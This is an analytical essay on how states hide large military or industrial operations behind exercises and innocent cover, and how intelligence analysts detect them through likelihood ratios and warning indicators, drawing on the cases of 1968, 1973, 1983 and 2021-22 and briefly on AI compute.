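# Hiding large military or industrial operations inside routine activity, and how they are detected

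## What it means to hide an operation inside routine activity

Armies and large industrial projects are hard to hide because they need people, fuel, buildings and months of work, which outsiders notice. States have therefore often let others see much of a secret operation but made it look ordinary. An invasion force might appear to be on manoeuvres, for example, or a wartime command bunker might resemble a research laboratory. The methods for detecting this kind of cover come mostly from military intelligence and from arms control, where inspectors have to judge whether a plant is doing only what its owner says.

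In 1968, after the Communist government of Czechoslovakia had begun to loosen party control and allow freer speech, the Soviet Union announced a series of summer exercises with its Warsaw Pact allies. A command and communications exercise ran from 20 to 30 June, a rear-services exercise (supply and transport) from 23 July to 10 August, and an air defence exercise from 11 to 20 August. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia early on 21 August. Western intelligence had watched them gather. According to a history by the CIA (2009), the agency's analysts concluded at the start of August that the Soviet high command had completed, in about two weeks, enough preparation to intervene if the political leaders wanted it. Those leaders did not decide to invade until 18 August, so for about two weeks even a full count of the vehicles could not have shown that an attack was coming.

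### Denial and deception

Intelligence writers distinguish two ways of misleading an observer, denial and deception. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) defines denial as the attempt to block information from which an opponent could learn the truth. Deception is the effort to make the opponent believe something untrue. An army practises denial if it bans foreign attachés from the roads while its lorries move, and deception if it lets them through and tells them the lorries are on manoeuvres. Caddell's *Deception 101* finds the same division in nature, where some animals are hard to see and others resemble something of little interest to a predator.

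Cover activity is real or staged activity that gives an observer an innocent explanation for the visible part of a hidden operation. It is a form of deception, though it need not involve a false statement. Bruce (2020), who worked on foreign deception at the CIA, includes "true but tailored" information in his definition of deception in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*. Much cover fits that description, such as a military exercise that actually takes place or a factory that does make fertiliser. Hamilton (1986), in *Deception in Soviet military doctrine and operations*, instead uses "cover" to mean withholding information, which is closer to denial.

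Most cases mix the two. In *Deception*, a paper for a 1972 seminar of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Davis and Grabo describe the Soviet plan to put missiles into Cuba in 1962 as having just two parts. Moscow made false and misleading statements about what it was doing there, and it kept what its ships carried below deck strictly secret.

### Why size works against secrecy

The Cuban force was relatively small, and Davis and Grabo report that no specific leak about the plans or cargoes reached the United States before it discovered the missiles. The operation in Czechoslovakia was larger. The rear-services exercise alone recalled reservists, took transport from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine, and by August nearly 40 Soviet divisions were moving. Each of these steps leaves a signature, an observable trace such as heat, traffic, power use or purchases. A bigger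 operation leaves more signatures in more places, and more people know about it.

Evidence from past battles also suggests that secrecy alone rarely accounts for surprise. Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, examined 168 battles between 1914 and 1968, and the journal's editor summarised his results at the head of Davis and Grabo's paper. Attackers achieved strategic surprise in 61 of the battles, and Whaley could credit passive security measures in only four of those. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82 per cent of the strategic surprises. These figures cover only successful surprises, so they do not show how often deception works. Whaley also estimated that deception planning made surprise eight times likelier, but commanders may plan deceptions for the operations they also prepare best in other ways, and wartime battles are an imperfect guide to hiding a secret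 factory in peacetime.

The longer a secret site is observed, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each month of observation has an independent 10 per cent chance of exposing the site, the chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent, so the observer has about a 72 per cent chance of finding it in that time.

Good cover undermines the assumption that each observation is an independent chance to detect an operation. If an analyst labels the first photograph of a site "laboratory", the next eleven will probably get the same label. Bruce describes two deep underground command facilities near Moscow, at Chekov and Sharapovo, which looked like research and development sites in American overhead imagery. A US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of images for anomalies and changes. The evidence had been in the archive for some time,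 but analysts had no reason to doubt the existing explanation for it.

### Three forms of cover

One form of hiding changes the observer's baseline, the level and pattern of activity they have come to expect. For years before 1968, Davis and Grabo write, the Soviet Union had announced its major exercises in Europe, and some exercise had always taken place at the stated time and in the stated area. Many American analysts therefore took that summer's announcements more or less at face value and reported the "exercises" in their briefings. Even after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, some post-mortems still described the exercises' scenarios, with the Soviet press as their only source. Moscow need not have planned this in advance, since honest announcements build trust whether or not anyone intends to exploit it. When a state deliberately repeats a harmless activity until the opponent stops reacting,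 this is called conditioning. The standard example is the Arab-Israeli war of 1973.

Another form gives a site or an organisation an innocent purpose, as at Chekov and Sharapovo. In the late 1920s Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden an air force, had "Advertising Squadrons" that ostensibly did skywriting. Godson and Wirtz identify them as the first operational units of the new German air force. They also report that, as the Allied commission inspecting German disarmament finished its work in 1926, a British naval inspector told his German counterpart, "Not one word you uttered was true." He then thanked him for giving explanations clever enough to put the Allies in a position to believe them. Hamilton holds that a deception fails if its audience does not believe it. The inspector's remark suggests that a deception can succeed even when observers privately disbelieve it,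 at least when they would rather not act and the explanation is good enough to accept.

In the remaining form, the hidden part is a small share of a large legitimate flow. A plant might process 5,000 kilograms of material a year and measure its annual total to within 25 kilograms. If somebody removes 5 kilograms, the books look much as they would if nothing had been taken. The hider doesn't need to disguise any buildings, and nearly everything an inspector sees is legitimate. The diversion has to stay small relative to the flow, so this form suits a hider who needs little or can wait.

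In all of these cases, the observer may see the signature clearly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Better cameras help only if they pick up something innocent activity would not produce.

### How much an observation should change one's mind

An indicator is an observation that is more likely if the hidden operation is under way than if it is not. How much more likely is its likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation given a hidden operation, divided by its probability given innocent activity. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says what to do with that number:

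posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the observer's odds on a hidden operation before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

In an invented case, 5 of 100 large troop gatherings near a border precede an attack and 95 are exercises, so the prior odds of an attack are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The observer raises an alarm whenever the army calls up reservists, which it does before 80 per cent of attacks and in 20 per cent of exercises. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, gives posterior odds of 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer, since the observer raises the alarm for 4 of the 5 attacks and 19 of the 95 exercises, so 4 of the 23 alarms are genuine.

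The 80 per cent in this example is the test's detection probability, the chance that it raises an alarm when a violation is taking place. The 20 per cent is its false alarm rate, the chance that it raises an alarm when no violation is taking place. If the army calls up nobody, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, and the probability of an attack falls from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. An observer can usually raise the detection probability by reacting to weaker signs, but this also produces more false alarms.

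If an attacker imitates an exercise perfectly, the observer is exactly as likely to see the same activity before an attack as during an exercise. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More observations of the same kind do not help, because multiplying by 1 again leaves the odds unchanged. The easier mistake is to feel reassured. In 1968 analysts relied on announcements that had never proved false in their experience. But that experience consisted of real exercises. Analysts could learn from it how often Moscow announced an exercise when it was holding one, but almost nothing about what it would announce when it was preparing to invade. An attacker who wanted cover would also announce an exercise, so the announcement was weak evidence of peace.

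Each form of cover pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Conditioning makes the warning sign common in harmless periods, which raises the false alarm rate. An apparent innocent purpose makes a site look, from above, the same as a harmless one. Diverting a small amount from a large flow changes the total by less than the normal measurement error.

Perfect imitation is rare because an operation eventually has to do what it exists to do. The Soviet vehicles that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 carried painted white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak equipment, a precaution that is clearly useful in an invasion but not in most exercises. If, again using invented figures, such markings appear before 60 per cent of attacks and in 2 per cent of exercises, the likelihood ratio is 30. The odds of an attack then rise from 4:19 to 120:19, a probability of about 86 per cent,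 which is a far larger increase than the call-up produced. The timing of the evidence matters as much as its strength. A US satellite photographed the crosses, but its film came back only after the invasion.

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios this way only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis, attack or exercise. A rear-services exercise involves both recalling reservists and requisitioning lorries, so an analyst who multiplies in a separate ratio for each counts much of the same evidence twice.

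The other caution is that an observer has less evidence about attacks than about exercises. Exercises are common, so the observer can estimate fairly well how often an army calls up reservists when it isn't planning to attack. The estimate for an army that is planning to attack rests on a handful of cases and a good deal of judgement. Davis and Grabo mention that information scientists had already offered Bayes' theorem to warning analysts. They did not reject it, but they put the study of past crises first because few analysts had ever worked on a live one. Apart from continuing problems in Southeast Asia and lesser conflicts, they could name three significant warning problems since 1967.

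Well-informed people can disagree even about the innocent side of the ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if no operation were under way. On 20 August 1968 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told President Johnson that an emergency meeting of the Soviet leadership, together with the military alert, most probably meant an invasion. Johnson, who had information that Helms lacked, answered "that Moscow meeting is to talk about us". Both men accepted that the meeting had taken place but disagreed about how likely such a meeting was if no invasion was coming, a disagreement that the formula at least makes explicit.

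### Computing as the routine activity

The same reasoning applies to large computing projects, particularly the making of AI models. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations these models require, and analysts often express the size of a large cluster as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, while inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. The unit of computation in a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 of these a second, so 100,000 of them, working at 40 per cent of that speed, would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A state might want to know which chips are training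 because training produces a rival's next model, whereas inference only uses an existing one. A regulator might want to know because some proposals would limit training above a set number of FLOP. Neither can find out just by counting chips, since the same chips can do both jobs and a data centre that serves millions of users has an innocent reason to own many of them.

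## Repeated exercises that teach an opponent not to react

Conditioning works even on an observer who can see the deployment clearly. When an army moves up to a border, the country on the other side cannot rule out an attack, so it calls up reservists, which takes people away from their jobs and costs money every day. No attack comes, and the reservists go home. When the army moves up again, the defender's leaders remember the expense and the false alarm, and they want stronger evidence before mobilizing again. After several rounds, they may be waiting for evidence that would appear only once an attack had begun.

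Repeated exercises burden the defender more than the army holding them. That army has to train anyway and picks the date, whereas a defender that mobilises in response disrupts its economy at a time it did not choose. During the Cold War, according to Hamilton, NATO kept a list of things the Warsaw Pact would probably do before attacking, and any large exercise set off many of them. Mobilising every time would have been very expensive and could have turned an exercise into a crisis, so NATO generally watched closely and did little else that the other side could observe. Hamilton calls the method the "dead volcano", a name he takes from the military writer P. H. Vigor, because people who live on a volcano's slope get used to a little smoke. The problem continued after the Cold War. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) notes that Russia passed off its preparations for the 2022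 invasion of Ukraine as training. Taiwan has to interpret each new round of Chinese drills.

A deployment that ends without an attack may have been preparation for a real one that the leaders called off, possibly because the defender reacted. The defender sees the same thing whether it was a drill or a cancelled attack, and is likely to treat both as false alarms. The two best-known examples of conditioning, Egypt in 1973 and the Soviet Union in 1968, may each include cancelled attacks.

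### Egypt and Israel, 1971 to 1973

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in June 1967, and afterwards the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists with civilian jobs, so the country could not stay mobilised for long. Anwar Sadat, who became Egypt's president in 1970, wanted Sinai back.

Chaim Herzog, a former director of Israeli military intelligence, counted four Egyptian mobilisations under Sadat. Hamilton lists them as the end of 1971, December 1972, April to May 1973, and September to October 1973, the last of which led to war. The total depends on which activities are included. The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) describes a run of exercises near the canal between May and August 1973, with Israel preparing for battle each time. Egyptian accounts often count about 22 call-ups of reservists in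 1973 alone, most of them small.

The spring deployment turned out to matter most. According to the defence blogger Corporal Frisk, who draws on Abraham Rabinovich's history of the war, Egypt massed troops, tanks and artillery on its side of the canal. It also brought up bridging equipment, and Libyan and Iraqi fighter squadrons joined the force. Eli Zeira, who headed Israel's military intelligence directorate, AMAN, judged the risk of war to be "very low". The general staff and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, disagreed. They didn't think war was certain either, but they wanted more readiness because being wrong would be so dangerous. Israel went on an alert code-named Blue-White that lasted into August, but no war came.

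Estimates of the cost to Israel vary, partly because writers disagree about how many reservists it called up that spring and whether to include the equipment and new units that the army hurried into service. Sadat claimed in his memoirs that Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had put the cost at ten million dollars each time Egypt made him mobilise, but other figures are several times higher. Sadat had a reason to dwell on the expense, since it made his plan look cleverer.

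The same pattern began again in the autumn. On the night of 24 to 25 September, Israeli intelligence spotted an Egyptian division moving towards the canal. The Egyptian press announced an exercise, Tahrir-41, for 1 to 7 October. Over the following days the Israelis watched Egypt call up reserves, cancel leave, work on its fortifications and put all three branches of its forces on higher alert. At the same time, Syria was building up its forces opposite the Golan Heights. It had about 850 tanks in forward positions, up from about 250 during the spring scare, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from 2. King Hussein of Jordan secretly came to Tel Aviv and warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria was preparing for war. In the last days before the attack, the Soviet Union began flying its citizens out.

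AMAN's leaders could explain most of this. They treated the Egyptian movements as the exercise Egypt had announced. They attributed the Syrian build-up to fear, since Syria might expect another blow after its air battle with Israel in September. General Aryeh Shalev, who ran AMAN's research, reminded Meir that his directorate had been right in May, and again rated the risk of war as low.

Several officers did not accept this. Israel Tal, the deputy chief of staff, insisted that Syria was about to attack. The AMAN officer responsible for Jordan got into a shouting match with Shalev over Hussein's warning, and the one responsible for Syria went around his superiors to alert the northern command. Lieutenant Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who ran AMAN's interception of communications, had gone to Czechoslovakia in 1969 to study the previous year's invasion, and came away believing that war differs from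 manoeuvres only in "the last stage on the last day". He asked to call up 200 intelligence reservists and to switch on the directorate's most secret listening equipment. Zeira refused, pointing out how closely the exercise resembled the one in May.

On 5 October AMAN circulated a long list of warning signs from both fronts. By then five of its six senior analysts for Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the ministers and generals who read AMAN's reports did not know that. Just after midnight the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, telephoned a warning from Ashraf Marwan, a well-connected Egyptian who spied for Israel. This left Israel only hours to mobilise its reserves. The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on* says that calling up, equipping and moving them normally took weeks, or days in an emergency. That morning the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for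 a general mobilisation. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on* says Meir and Dayan refused, but in other accounts Meir approved a large partial mobilisation. That afternoon five Egyptian divisions crossed the canal and three Syrian divisions attacked on the Golan.

### Egyptian deception or Israeli assumptions

In Egypt, the deception plan gets much of the credit. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* calls it "a pivotal tipping point". In 1974 the Agranat Commission, the Israeli state inquiry led by the president of the Supreme Court, instead emphasized that AMAN had held too firmly to "the conception". According to this belief, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and hold off the Israeli air force, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. On this view, Israel would have explained the signs away even if Egypt had never held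 an exercise before. The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming* also starts from mistaken Israeli assumptions, and finds that the United States shared them.

Egypt may not have set out to condition Israel. Hamilton relays Herzog's account that Sadat really meant to attack in 1971 and again in 1972, and cancelled both times. Sadat's intentions in the spring of 1973 are less clear. Hamilton thinks he may have noticed by then how the earlier mobilisations had affected Israeli reactions, and started to exploit the effect. The mobilisations could have conditioned Israel without anyone planning it, so this counts more against a deliberate Egyptian plan than against conditioning.

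Looking at who was misled is a better test. If the repeated alarms were the main cause, people who had sat through the same alarms should have relaxed to about the same degree, but most of AMAN's senior analysts for the two countries had seen every previous exercise and still expected war by 5 October. American analysts missed the war too, although the United States had not paid for any Israeli call-up and so had no financial reason for reluctance. The Egyptian exercises also could not have taught anyone to ignore the Syrian tanks when their number had more than tripled. This evidence favours the assumptions as the main cause.

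Comparing the spring with the autumn supports the conditioning explanation. Zeira played down the risk of war both times, relying on the same conception. In the spring the general staff got its alert anyway, but in the autumn his assessment prevailed until the day before the war. One important difference was that he had been right in the spring, which both he and Shalev used as an argument. So the conception probably explains why the heads of AMAN dismissed the signs, while the false alarm in May helps to explain why others let them. I would be surprised if either had been enough alone, though the conception looks like the larger cause.

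The two explanations also overlap, because good deception reinforces what the target already believes. Israeli spies reported that Egypt had placed large orders for weapons and spare parts, and according to The Week, Israeli leaders asked whether a country so short of both would prepare for war. In 1972 Sadat sent home his nearly 20,000 Soviet military advisers after a quarrel with Moscow that The Week regards as staged. Either way, Israel took their departure as a sign that war was far off. There were also more ordinary failures. An essay in the CIA's reading room (2012) notes that the State Department, the White House and the CIA did not tell one another about their separate back channels to Egypt, so each had to judge the situation from part of the evidence.

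### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Before the invasion that Ben-Porat had studied, by contrast, the Czechoslovak government never mobilised against the Soviet exercises, so it never bore the expense of a false alarm. It lived with Soviet troops on the country's borders, and sometimes inside them, for more than three months.

The first movements came in spring. On 9 May the CIA reported that Soviet troops in Poland were heading south past Kraków towards the border, and judged that Moscow was making a show of force to get Prague to slow its reforms. The Czech historian Daniel Povolný suspects that Moscow was preparing to invade. He says in Radio Prague International's *"It still impacts Czech opinion on Russia"* that at least seven Soviet and two Polish divisions had gathered under the guise of an exercise, for an invasion planned for 9 to 10 May. He thinks the June exercise was a second attempt and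 that a third came at the end of July. This is his own interpretation of the information he has found. If he is right, the three threats that Western analysts saw come to nothing were postponed invasions.

The June exercise, Šumava, took place in Czechoslovakia with the government's agreement. According to the timeline in the CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence*, the first foreign troops arrived on 31 May, nearly three weeks before the official start. Maier (2016) writes in *A Little Masquerade* that the Soviet command kept adding soldiers beyond the agreed limit. He also describes the dispute over Moscow's aim, which might have been to pressure Prague, to put forces in place for an invasion already planned, or to try pressure first and keep invasion in reserve.

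Then the troops were slow to leave. Czechoslovak officials announced at the end of June that the manoeuvres were over, but the Warsaw Pact command did not say so until 11 July. The N.Z. Press Association's *PACT EXERCISES No Date For End Of Withdrawal* reported from Prague that nobody had given a date for completing the withdrawal. On 23 July Czechoslovak military officials said 5,000 to 6,000 Soviet soldiers were still in the country. The last of them left on 3 August but stopped just across the border, and Western observers noticed that the troops had left their route signs standing along the roads back into Czechoslovakia.

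By that time the next exercises had begun. On 23 July, the day it became known that Soviet leaders would negotiate with the Czechoslovak leadership at the border town of Čierna, Moscow announced the rear-services exercise. Hamilton describes it as the largest logistics exercise Soviet ground forces had yet held. A week later Moscow extended it to East Germany and Poland. The air defence exercise began the day after the rear-services exercise ended, together with a communications exercise, and on 16 August the manoeuvres spread to Hungary. Every day from 23 July until the invasion, there was an announced exercise to account for the traffic. Hamilton adds that Soviet officers persuaded Czechoslovak commanders to send large amounts of fuel and ammunition to East Germany, supposedly for one of these exercises, which left the Czechoslovak army with less to fight with.

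Political tensions eased while the forces stayed in place. The Soviet press stopped attacking Czechoslovakia in the first two weeks of August. Leaders of the Warsaw Pact countries signed a friendly communiqué in Bratislava, and most of the Politburo went on holiday near the Black Sea. In Washington, fear of an intervention subsided. On 18 August Western listening posts detected a Soviet military communications blackout across Central Europe. At 11 p.m. on 20 August a Soviet special forces battalion landed at Prague airport, and 11 minutes later NATO's radar operators found that jamming had blanked out the airspace around the city. Twenty divisions, some 250,000 men, crossed the borders, and ten more Soviet divisions moved into the positions vacated by the invading force. Alexander Dubček, the Czechoslovak leader, later said he had had "no suspicion, no indication" that anyone would do this.

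Opinions differ on how well Western intelligence did. Radio Prague International's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* reports that the agency warned on 2 August that an invasion could come two weeks later. This seems to be a misreading, because the CIA memorandum gave no date for an attack and the two weeks were the time the Soviet preparations had taken. By contrast, NATO's Military Committee found that "not a single evaluation" had predicted the invasion, according to Spiegel Online's *The West was caught by surprise when Soviet tanks crushed the Prague Spring*. *From Spring Part Two*, a history by the US National Security Agency, answers "yes and no" to whether the invasion was an intelligence failure.

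These verdicts can be reconciled. Analysts reported that the Warsaw Pact was able to invade but did not say firmly that it would. *Intelligence, warning, and policy* argues that the warnings were too weak to shift the belief that Moscow would hold back. One of NATO's indicators made that belief easier to keep. Hamilton notes that NATO expected the Soviet army group in East Germany, the best trained of the Soviet forces in Europe, to move before any invasion, and it did not move.

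Hamilton argues that months of exercises dulled the Czechoslovak leaders' sense of urgency, but he concedes that nobody can confirm the Soviet Union intended this. The case for deliberate conditioning is weaker here than for Egypt in 1973. Dubček had other reasons to be calm, since he thought he had just reached an understanding with Moscow. The exercises provided cover for the build-up, but it is harder to show that they also changed how people reacted to it.

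### What twenty harmless exercises are worth

An observer who wants to turn a run of harmless exercises into a probability could use Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens next time as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule starts by treating every value of p, the unknown chance that an exercise is an attack, as equally likely. After n exercises with no attack, Bayes' rule weights each value in proportion to (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). After 20 harmless exercises, the chance that the next one is an attack is therefore 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

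The estimated chance of war depends on which earlier events the observer counts, and the rule gives no way to choose them. Using Herzog's three earlier mobilisations, the rule would have given Israel a 1 in 5 chance of war in October 1973. Using 22 call-ups of reservists, it would have given 1 in 24, or about 4.2 per cent. The rule also counts each cancelled attack as a harmless exercise. If Sadat meant to attack in 1971 and 1972, two of Herzog's three mobilisations had nearly led to war.

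The more serious fault is that the rule treats the exercises as separate draws with the same fixed chance of an attack, when an opponent who is conditioning the observer decides how many harmless exercises to hold. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the neighbour is an ordinary army that will never attack, and a 30 per cent chance that it is a patient attacker who plans exactly 20 harmless exercises and then an invasion. Both would certainly hold 20 harmless exercises, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing those exercises should not change the observer's estimate. The chance that the twenty-first exercise is an attack is still 30 per cent, while Laplace's rule gives 4.5 per cent. The attacker chose 20 because that was enough to make the observer relax, and could have held 50 if the observer had needed 50.

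A real attacker would probably watch how the defender reacts and strike the first time the defender does not go on alert. It would not fix the number of exercises in advance. All the harmless exercises would then have taken place while the defender was on alert, so they give no information about what happens when it is not.

Twenty harmless exercises almost rule out a hasty neighbour. If it had a 20 per cent chance of attacking at each exercise, regardless of the response, it would get through all 20 peacefully only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20). The observer still needs other evidence to tell an ordinary army from a patient attacker.

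### When mobilising is worth the cost

A low probability of attack does not settle whether to react. The usual rule compares the cost of acting with the loss it would prevent:

mobilise if p × L > C

Here p is the probability of an attack, C is the cost of mobilising, and L is the loss that mobilising would avoid. L is smaller than the total loss from the war, because a mobilised country still suffers losses. Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold of C/L, and mobilising is worthwhile when p is above it.

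If each mobilisation costs Sadat's ten million dollars, and mobilising in time would save Israel the equivalent of a billion dollars in lives, equipment and territory, the threshold is 1 per cent. The billion is invented, but it hardly seems too high for a war on two fronts. At that threshold, a government could mobilise 99 times for nothing, be right the hundredth time, and break even. Even the 4.5 per cent from Laplace's rule is well above it, and gives an expected saving of 45 million dollars for each ten million spent. On money alone, 20 false alarms are far too few to justify not mobilising.

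Some governments stop reacting because they come to believe that the risk is far lower than a simple count would suggest, as AMAN's leaders did. Others consider harms that do not appear in the budget. A call-up might frighten the other side into attacking, make the defender look like the aggressor, or use up the public's patience for the next one. If counting these harms brings the cost of mobilising to 100 million dollars, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The choice of estimate then matters, because a government that trusts Laplace's 4.5 per cent stays at home, while one that allows a 30 per cent chance of a patient attacker mobilises. Conditioning does its damage when the threshold is above the risk estimated from the harmless record but below the true risk.

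Waiting for p to rise may also reduce L, because a late mobilisation prevents less of the loss. When Tahrir-41 began on 1 October 1973, Israel had five days to mobilise, which might just have been enough. By the morning of 6 October, war was close to certain, but much of the loss that mobilising could have prevented was no longer avoidable.

A government can also take a smaller step than mobilising. The 200 reservists Ben-Porat asked for would have cost almost nothing compared with a general call-up. Switching on the secret equipment carried some risk of exposing it, but what it picked up might have shown whether Egypt was really holding an exercise. By the same rule, even a very small chance of war justified his request, and Zeira's own assessment did not clearly put the chance lower than that. Refusing Ben-Porat was perhaps the hardest decision of that autumn to defend on what people knew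 at the time. An inspectorate with hundreds of sites to watch must make the same calculation with many more false alarms, so it has even more use for follow-up checks that take few resources.

### Able Archer 83

The opposite mistake is to take an exercise for an attack. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with Moscow were very tense that autumn, and Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack for more than two years. During the exercise the Soviet Union put some air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw reports of unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level.

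How close this came to disaster is still disputed. A 1984 US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and disagreed. It thought the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger" without realising it. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles, drawing on Soviet sources, argued that the Soviet leadership never feared that the exercise was cover for an attack. The alert is well documented, but the records that would show what the Politburo believed are mostly still closed, so the claim that Soviet leaders feared an attack is inferred from what their forces did.

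Perroots noticed unusual military activity in 1983, could not fully explain it, and chose not to respond. Zeira had made the same choice in 1973, with far worse results. Responding was riskier for Perroots, because a matching American alert could have confirmed the fear that had caused the Soviet one. An unnecessary call-up in 1973 would have wasted money and might have raised tension.

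## Telling an exercise from preparations for an attack

Perroots and Zeira each had to judge unusual troop movements quickly. Intelligence services try to do part of that work in advance. In quiet periods, their analysts list the steps an army must take before it attacks, mark those an exercise wouldn't require, and watch for them. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) call this the "indicators and warning" method in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*. Their account relies heavily on Cynthia Grabo, who had studied the missed signs of 1968 with Davis.

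Exercises are hard to tell from preparations for an attack because armies use them to rehearse for war, so most preparations for war also appear in a big exercise. The useful signs are the preparations a commander would leave out of an exercise because they are too expensive or hard to undo. A country can announce manoeuvres at no cost, but it would gain almost nothing from the expense of taking blood from civilian hospitals and trucking it to a border unless it planned to attack.

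### What each sign is worth

The figures below are invented to show how the likelihood ratio ranks the usual signs. An experienced analyst would dispute several of the figures.

| Sign | Share of attacks that show it | Share of large exercises that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood supplies near the border | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| A force larger than any recent exercise | 80% | 10% | 8 |
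| Troops still in place after the announced end | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Ammunition far beyond training needs | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Units from distant regions | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Large fuel stocks near the border | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Bridging equipment at the front | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Field command posts linked and working | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

The first sign of a planned attack to look for is blood supplies being moved forward. Refrigerated red cells keep for about six weeks, so an army that moves them must use them soon or throw them away. Field hospitals are a weaker sign because medical units also set them up for training.

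Ammunition is a more telling sign than fuel. It is heavy and dangerous to store in the open, and troops in training fire blanks and a limited number of live rounds, whereas an invasion needs enough shells for weeks. Tanks burn fuel on manoeuvres too, so only the quantity might reveal an attack. Bridging equipment matters more where there is a river to cross, but Egypt brought its bridges up to the canal in the spring of 1973 and did not use them until October. Command links are the weakest sign in the table because a command-post exercise such as Able Archer consists almost entirely of them.

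Armies also practise moving units over long distances. Such a move is stronger evidence of preparations for an attack if it strips another frontier of its defenders, because the army is then accepting a risk there.

The size of a force is informative only when compared with its usual size. In October 2026 the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace think tank, examined satellite images of 11 airbases in China's western desert. According to Indian Defense News' *China Concentrates J-20 Fighters And H-6 Bombers In Massive Air Exercise* (2026), the institute counted almost 300 aircraft where 80 to 100 are normal. Transports and refuelling tankers had arrived before the fighters and bombers. The institute thought this was very likely Red Sword, an exercise China has held in the region before, although the buildup could look like preparation for war. The same increase on the coast opposite Taiwan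 would have been far more alarming.

Duration is a useful sign because an army that was only exercising can easily go home on time, and staying longer wears out soldiers and vehicles, especially in winter. However, the observer learns nothing from this sign until the announced end date has passed.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. Using the figures in the table, the absence of blood supplies has a likelihood ratio of 30/95, which reduces the odds of an attack to about a third of their previous value, provided the observer would have noticed the blood if it had been there.

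The strongest signs of an attack tend to come late. An attacker has to assemble a large force months ahead, but can wait until the last weeks to bring in blood for the wounded.

### Russia's build-up, March 2021 to February 2022

In March 2021 Russia moved most of the combat units of its 41st Combined Arms Army from Siberia to a training range at Pogonovo, south of Voronezh. Units from the eastern Caucasus set up an equipment store in Crimea. *When Russia Went to War* (Muzyka, 2022) describes these moves as the start of the largest deployment exercise the Russian armed forces had ever held. Muzyka, an independent defence analyst, had published his own list of indicators in 2020, although he designed it to detect an attack on NATO.

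Moscow called the April phase a "surprise check" of its forces and said it was responding to NATO. Ukrainian sources put the number of troops at up to 80,000. US intelligence had hints that President Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to make the case for military action, so President Joe Biden phoned him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day the Russian army announced that the exercises were over. But part of the 41st Army was still at Pogonovo in the autumn.

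Zapad-21, the latest of the exercises that Russia and Belarus hold together every four years, followed in September. Russia suggested that up to 200,000 troops took part, a figure that War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022) calls grossly inflated. Such exaggeration can mislead observers by making a later gathering of 150,000 look less exceptional. The main activity took place at Mulino, far from Ukraine. Muzyka thinks Russia probably used it to practise cooperation between the special forces and airborne brigades that later attacked Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv.

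British officials were more worried by what happened after the exercise than by the exercise itself. Gustafson and colleagues report that prominent units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. Both are among the stronger signs in the table.

Between October and January the 41st Army moved to Yelnya, in the Smolensk region, and parts of the 1st Guards Tank Army took its place at Pogonovo. Other units began arriving near Kursk in December. At Valuyki, close to the border, Russia took equipment out of storage and formed a new motor rifle regiment. Muzyka treats this as a key indicator. An exercise uses regiments that already exist, and creating one is slow and expensive to reverse. However, an army that was expanding without planning an attack would also form new regiments.

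Analysts counted Russia's force near Ukraine in battalion tactical groups, which are battalions with their own artillery and other support, usually 600 to 1,000 soldiers each. Before March 2021, Russia kept about 20 to 25 of these groups there. By the end of January 2022, the number had grown four- or fivefold, to between 80 and 125, and Muzyka puts it at 100 to 120 in February. In December 2021, US officials estimated that Russia had 70,000 troops in place and could reach 175,000.

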